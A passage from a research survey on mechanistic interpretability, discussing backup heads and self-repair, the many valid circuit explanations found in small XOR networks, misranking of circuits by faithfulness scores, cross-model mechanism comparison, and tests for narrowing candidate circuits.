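The late MLPs can also produce what looks like a backup. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes the subtraction too, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no second route to the answer has taken over.

The backup heads in the John and Mary task look more like a real alternative. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also copy names in other text when nothing has been removed. Giving them the residual stream that the main name-copying heads normally read made them start copying names in this task too. Perhaps both groups of heads respond to the same signal, and the main heads, which come earlier, remove it once they have copied the name.

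*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers partly cancel each other even in normal runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

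Removing a layer from such a model would probably also remove much of the correction, so the layer would seem less important than it is. But Patrawala and colleagues did not measure how much the models recover after a removal. GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show the pattern, so this kind of correction can't explain all self-repair.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Redundancy is one reason why several circuits can fit the same evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, so that they could count the explanations that pass the usual tests. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

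They ran every possible part of this network on its own and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs:

| Inputs | Neuron's value | Read as OR (cut between 0 and 1) | Read as AND (cut between 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

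Later neurons rule out some readings, but the circuits still had an average of 535.8 each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could stand for each algorithm's variables. They tested the candidates with interchange interventions and found 159 ways of matching variables to neurons that scored perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm. Simple groups of neurons were enough to fit these two algorithms, whereas Sutter, Minder and colleagues needed very flexible alignment maps to fit almost any algorithm to a network.

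No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one reading. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms.

These totals overstate how many substantially different explanations there are, because two circuits count separately even if they differ only by an extra connection that has no effect. The simplest description of the neuron in the table is that it counts the inputs equal to 1, which accounts for both readings. The search could not return that description because it allowed only logic gates. Merging near-duplicates would still leave more than one explanation, because two different algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly.

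It is less clear how far the result applies to language models, because nobody can run an exhaustive search on a transformer with billions of parameters. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model has to do far more with its weights. But larger networks had more explanations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

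### A higher score for a worse circuit

When several circuits are available, researchers usually prefer the one with the highest faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this picks the better circuit. It compared circuits of equal size on four tasks in pretrained language models and ten tasks from InterpBench, the collection of small transformers with known circuits.

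Each circuit's faithfulness score measured how closely its output distribution matched the full model's on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, the researchers measured how often the circuit gave the right kind of answer, which on most tasks meant the same answer as the full model. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the second test.

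The table shows how often this happened with circuits from four search methods on the pretrained models. The second test always replaced activations outside the circuit with those from other prompts, while the faithfulness score used either the same method or zeros:

| Search method | Misranked, other prompts | Average loss, in points | Misranked, zeros | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
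| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| With integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Subnetwork probing of connections | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

The rates for activations from other prompts sound worse than they are. The average loss was at most two percentage points, and on a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three answers out of 300. Some of these pairs may be misranked by chance. The losses with zeros are sometimes much larger, but they partly reflect the difference in results between two kinds of ablation, which Miller and colleagues had already shown to be large.

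Geng and colleagues' explanation is that the ablation distorts the inputs to the circuit's own components. A circuit may score well because it still works with the replaced activations, not because it does what the model does. To test this, they took 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored the full model's activations on some of the connections outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 selections of connections for each pair, and for 96 pairs they found one that corrected the ranking on both sets, so the ranking can depend on the surrounding activations. Since the search had many attempts, it would help to know how often it could also reverse a correct ranking.

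Their second test measures behaviour, so it can't show that the better circuit is the true mechanism. On this test, the published circuit for completing Python documentation, which was found by careful manual work, gave the model's answer only 34% of the time. Three of the four search methods produced circuits that did better on average.

### Do two models work the same way?

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* addresses the easier question of whether two models use the same algorithm, whatever that algorithm is. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Finding one network that fits both, as Méloux and colleagues did, therefore doesn't show that the interpretations are equivalent.

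Researchers can't check every possible model, so the paper proposes an approximation:

1. Make a variant of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact.
2. Check whether each model's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other model.
3. Repeat this $n$ times and count the "yes" answers, $s$, out of two per round. The score, called congruity, is

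$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the two models always resemble their own variants more, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0. If the comparison does no better than chance, $s/n$ and the score are both about 1.

The researchers tested this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs and made 100 transformers from each. Pairs of models built from the same program scored high. Pairs built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs built from a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01. The score can therefore reflect broad similarities between algorithms as well as exact matches.

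On the John and Mary task, the researchers compared GPT-2 and Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. This pattern is expected, since earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. However, models in the same family also share training data and an architecture, which could themselves make the models' activations similar. The method also needs a circuit to start from, to identify which components can be changed safely. If that circuit leaves out a backup path, some of the variants may no longer use the original algorithm.

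### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that if an explanation predicts what a model will do and helps people control it, the existence of another equally good explanation may not matter. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but predict the same motion.

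This is a good reply when the rival explanations predict the same result for every intervention that anyone plans to make. It fails if either of two attention heads is enough to produce the behaviour and the explanation mentions only one. Someone who used that explanation to delete a fact from a model might disable only that head, and the model could still produce the fact through the other.

Researchers should therefore list the interventions whose effects an explanation is meant to predict, and test it on some that they didn't use to choose it. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passed this kind of test by correctly predicting new mistakes on long lists. Another circuit that averages over the text might have predicted the same mistakes, but either circuit is enough for someone who only wants to know when the model will fail.

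### Tests that narrow the candidates

Stricter tests can rule out some explanations. The simplest is to prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one explanation in their experiments. They suggest moving closer to full causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out any component.

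Shi and colleagues (2024), whose work Geng and colleagues cite, developed statistical tests for three properties of a circuit. It should preserve the behaviour when it runs alone, the model should lose the behaviour without it, and it should have no unnecessary parts. Such tests can show that a good score is unlikely to be luck. But redundancy can make the three requirements conflict if researchers check for unnecessary parts by removing one at a time:

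| Proposed circuit, when either head is enough | Works alone | The model fails without it | Every part matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | No |

No circuit passes all three tests. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their own minimality test by first removing other components, which shows that component A matters once component B is gone. But this brings back the problem of choosing which combinations of components to remove.

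Researchers can also check whether a search finds the same circuit each time. Chen and colleagues ran their searches with 30 random seeds and found that combining removals with restorations made the results more consistent. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the John and Mary task, the average difference between two circuits fell by about 22 connections for ACDC and about 90 for a method that learns which connections to keep.

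However, consistent results are only weak evidence that a method has found the whole mechanism. Plain attribution patching varied much less between seeds than the other methods. But according to Chen and colleagues' analysis, it misses every connection that has a substitute when it estimates only the effects of removals, so it can leave out the same backups every time.

Zhang and Wang cite work on provable robustness, which aims to prove properties of a circuit instead of estimating them from samples. A proof could go further than repeated runs by showing that a circuit matches the model for every input in a stated range. But if either head is enough, this could be proved both for a circuit with only A and for a circuit with only B.
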